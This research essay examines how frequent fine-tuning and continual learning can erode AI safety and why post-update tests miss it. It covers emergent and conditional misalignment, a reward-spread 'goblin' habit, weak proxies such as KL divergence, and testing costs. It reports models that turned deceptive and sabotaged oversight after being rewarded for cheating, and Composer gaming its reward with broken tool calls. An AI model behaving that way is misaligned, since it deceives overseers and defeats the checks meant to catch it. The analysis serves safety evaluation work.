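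*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that the loss of safety is "a structural property of fine-tuning itself". That seems too strong, since distillation mostly prevented the loss. These experiments also used small, fairly old models, and the effect varies between models. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests, ordinary updates raised Gemma 2 9B's rate of harmful answers only from 2.1% to 8.5%.

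### Emergent misalignment

Harmful training data can change a model's behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions on each subject and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They tested each copy on 44 prompts, most unrelated to its training. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the correct answers did not. One copy trained on bad car maintenance advice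 suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones and are presumably harder to filter out.

A model that learned from users' feedback would probably be trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could also cause emergent misalignment when they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers. When they instead rewarded cheating on real coding tasks, the model became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

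The same update can affect one model badly and another hardly at all. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 sets of data that can cause emergent misalignment. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour and, for each, calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20% of answers before the update and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Larger models were not clearly safer. The two newest models had the lowest shifts, which is encouraging. However, Qwen's result may partly reflect its unusual design, because the update left many of its components untouched. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they could not measure how much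 results vary between training runs.

### Very small updates

An update can cause emergent misalignment while changing very little. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a matrix of weights W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + AB

At rank 1, the lowest setting, A is a single column of numbers and B is a single row. The rank-1 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has only 8,192 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Domingues and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which a single rank-1 adapter produced emergent misalignment.

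Even smaller updates can change what a model can do. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters. Its average score on six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the parameters had raised it to 55.2% in earlier work, so adjusting 13 numbers achieved about two-thirds of that gain. The model presumably already had most of the skill, and the update made it use that skill more often. The experiment tested maths, not safety, but it shows that small size is not a sufficient reason to dismiss an update.

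### When a retest misses the problem

A developer could retest the model after every update, but the usual questions may not reveal what has changed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the coding data, the figure rose to 22.3%.

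The same pattern appeared with recipes. GPT-4o was trained on a set in which 20% of the recipes were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe. It then gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to someone who was bored on a fishing trip. A test of 3,000 prompts that never mentioned the sea could have found no misaligned answers.

Wang and colleagues reported that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still found misalignment when the prompt contained coding cues, so the benign examples may have hidden some of the problem. To look for such effects, evaluators need prompts that resemble the update's training data. If a model learned from its users, evaluators would have to write new tests based on what people had recently been asking it.

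Short tests can also miss changes in particular behaviours. Domingues and colleagues compared their results with those from a standard set of eight questions. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced a score of zero on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on a set of wrong maths answers also produced a score of zero but shifted deception by 0.31.

### How the goblins spread

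OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of the same kind in ChatGPT, which used the word "goblin" 175% more after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI noticed the increase in November 2025 but did not find the cause until after it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

ChatGPT mentioned goblins about 78 times as often in replies to users who had chosen its "Nerdy" personality as in its other replies. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for sounding nerdy, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

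The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins grew by almost the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, then became training data and strengthened the habit. It retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

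Nobody had been testing for goblins, so no test score fell sharply enough to reveal the problem. Users and employees noticed it because the word is odd. A slight tendency to agree with users or to skip a safety warning could spread in the same way and be much harder to spot. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the goblins and emergent misalignment as analogues of what continual learning could do. The comparison is reasonable but indirect, because in both cases developers did the training before anyone used the resulting model.

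### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

A large change to a network's weights can leave its outputs the same. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 10 and then by 0.5 gives the same outputs if those weights become 20 and 0.25, since both pairs multiply to 5. Changing only the second weight, from 0.5 to 0.4, cuts every output by a fifth, although this change is about a hundred times smaller.

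*RL's Razor* (2025) found much the same in real training. It compared ways to predict how much earlier ability a model would lose while learning a new task. Three measures of weight change scored between 0.34 and 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Some small changes caused a loss of ability even though some large ones caused none.

A better predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved:

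KL = sum over all outputs of P_old × ln(P_old / P_new)

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much ability was lost. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 in its own experiments, so KL explained about 27% of the variation there. It notes that the 96% figure came mostly from synthetic tasks. Neither figure is about safety.

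The average KL divergence can also be small when a rare but serious behaviour has changed. Suppose a model used to comply with a dangerous request 0.1% of the time and now complies 10% of the time. If we count only whether it refuses or complies, the KL divergence on that request is about 0.1. If one request in 10,000 is of this kind and nothing else has changed, the average over all traffic is about 0.00001, even though compliance with those requests has risen a hundredfold.

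Measurements inside the network can also miss large differences in behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. In Mistral, ordinary updates and updates with replay rotated this pattern by almost the same amount, but the model answered 69.6% of harmful requests after ordinary updates and 1.0% after updates with replay.

### Evidence that would let old tests stand

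To skip some retesting, a developer would need a rule that connects something easy to measure with a limit on failures. The rule might be that if the KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts stays below a certain value, no listed behaviour gets worse by more than 0.05 percentage points. The developer would then have to check the rule on updates that were not used to create it. The check should cover long series of updates in different orders, measure each behaviour separately, and include prompts that resemble the new training data.

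If 1,000 updates all satisfied the rule, the developer could be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of similar updates would break it. Collecting 1,000 updates would take about 208 days at one every five hours. If the developer then updated hourly, up to 26 updates a year could still break the rule. The calculation also assumes that future updates resemble past ones, which is doubtful if users start asking for different things.

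Signals from inside a model might give earlier warnings of misalignment. Wang and colleagues identified an internal feature, which they call a "toxic persona", that sometimes revealed misalignment before the model's answers did. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before an update could help predict its alignment scores afterwards. Developers could use these signals to decide which updates to test first, but the signals have not yet shown that an update is safe to leave untested.

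### Cursor's frequent releases

Cursor already updates models several times a day. Jackson and colleagues report that it can release a new checkpoint of Composer about every five hours, after running test suites that include its own benchmark, CursorBench. Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, has an even faster cycle. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. They mention no tests before each release, although Cursor may run some.

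Cursor releases new versions quickly partly because of its training method. Reinforcement learning works best on answers from the version it is about to adjust, so after each adjustment Cursor needs fresh data from the new version. Slower releases would mean training on older data, which could make the model worse.

Tab's narrow job makes this easier to manage. A simplified version of its reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion's expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and each version gets 25 to 33 million before the next one replaces it. A one-in-a-million failure would therefore occur about 30 times per version, though somebody would still have to recognise it.

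Composer does more varied work, and its reward has been easier to exploit. It learned to put off risky edits, and it began to issue broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken calls, so they never received a negative reward. Cursor now counts them as failures.

Despite this pace, each version of Cursor's model stays fixed until the next one replaces it. A test of one version may be out of date within hours, but it still describes a model that people used.

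### Four ways to update, and the tests they need

The table shows how many test prompts a developer would need each day to run the 3,000-prompt test described earlier on every set of weights. A continuously learning model has no natural versions, so its figure is based on one test an hour.

| Way of updating | Example | New sets of weights | Test prompts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional releases | Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | One in 84 days | About 36 |
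| Frequent releases, each tested first | Composer at its fastest | Nearly 5 a day | 14,400 |
| One continuously learning model | A shared model, tested hourly | 24 a day | 72,000 |
| Separate weights for each user | 10 million users, hourly updates | 240 million a day | 720 billion |

Running 72,000 prompts a day is feasible for one shared model, since that is less than 1% of the traffic of a service with 10 million requests a day. Reviewers' time is a bigger problem, because checking 1% of the answers at five minutes each would take 60 hours a day. Some tests, such as long cybersecurity exercises, would also take far longer than the hour that each version lasts.

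Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A version with a 0.1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a developer tested 24 such versions in a day, the chance that at least one would pass is about 71%. A developer who kept adjusting and retesting until a version passed would therefore need a stricter test.

The developer of a shared model could run fewer tests by spreading the 3,000 prompts over the day, with 125 for each hourly version. If none failed, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the average failure rate across the day's versions was no higher than about 0.1%. But the bound for any single version would be 2.4%, and the developer would get these results only after people had used the versions.

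Separate weights for each user are far harder to test. A user who makes 20 requests a day and gets hourly updates would send less than one request to each version on average, yet each version would need 3,000 test prompts. Testing would therefore take 3,600 times as many requests as users made. Cursor is exploring an intermediate option, tailoring Composer to particular organisations. With 1,000 organisations and an update every five hours, full testing would take 14.4 million prompts a day.

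Smaller adapters would reduce the storage needed for separate weights, but not the testing. Ten million adapters of 26 bytes, the size Morris and colleagues used, would fit in 260 megabytes, but the developer would still have 10 million different models to test.

The developer could instead pick 3,000 users' copies at random and test each with a single prompt. If none failed, the average failure rate across all 10 million copies would probably be below 0.1%, but 10,000 people could still have a copy that failed every time.
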